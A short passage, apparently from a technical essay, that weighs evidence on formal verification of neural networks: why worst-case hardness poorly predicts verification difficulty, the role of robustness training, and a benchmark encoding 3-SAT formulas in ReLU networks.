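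The results are therefore good evidence that worst-case hardness poorly predicts how hard it is to verify the networks people submit, but weaker evidence that simplicity bias explains the successes. Gradient descent trained nearly all of these image classifiers, but most of the proofs concern networks with additional training for robustness or verification, or cover only very small changes to the image. If ordinary training were enough to make proofs short, engineers would have little reason to give up accuracy for networks that are easier to verify.

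Even a perfect score can be weak evidence about larger networks. One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them unsatisfiable, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The construction differs from Soltanalian's but has the same purpose. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, decided all 100 queries. The largest formulas have only 100 variables, too few for exponential growth in proof length to matter.
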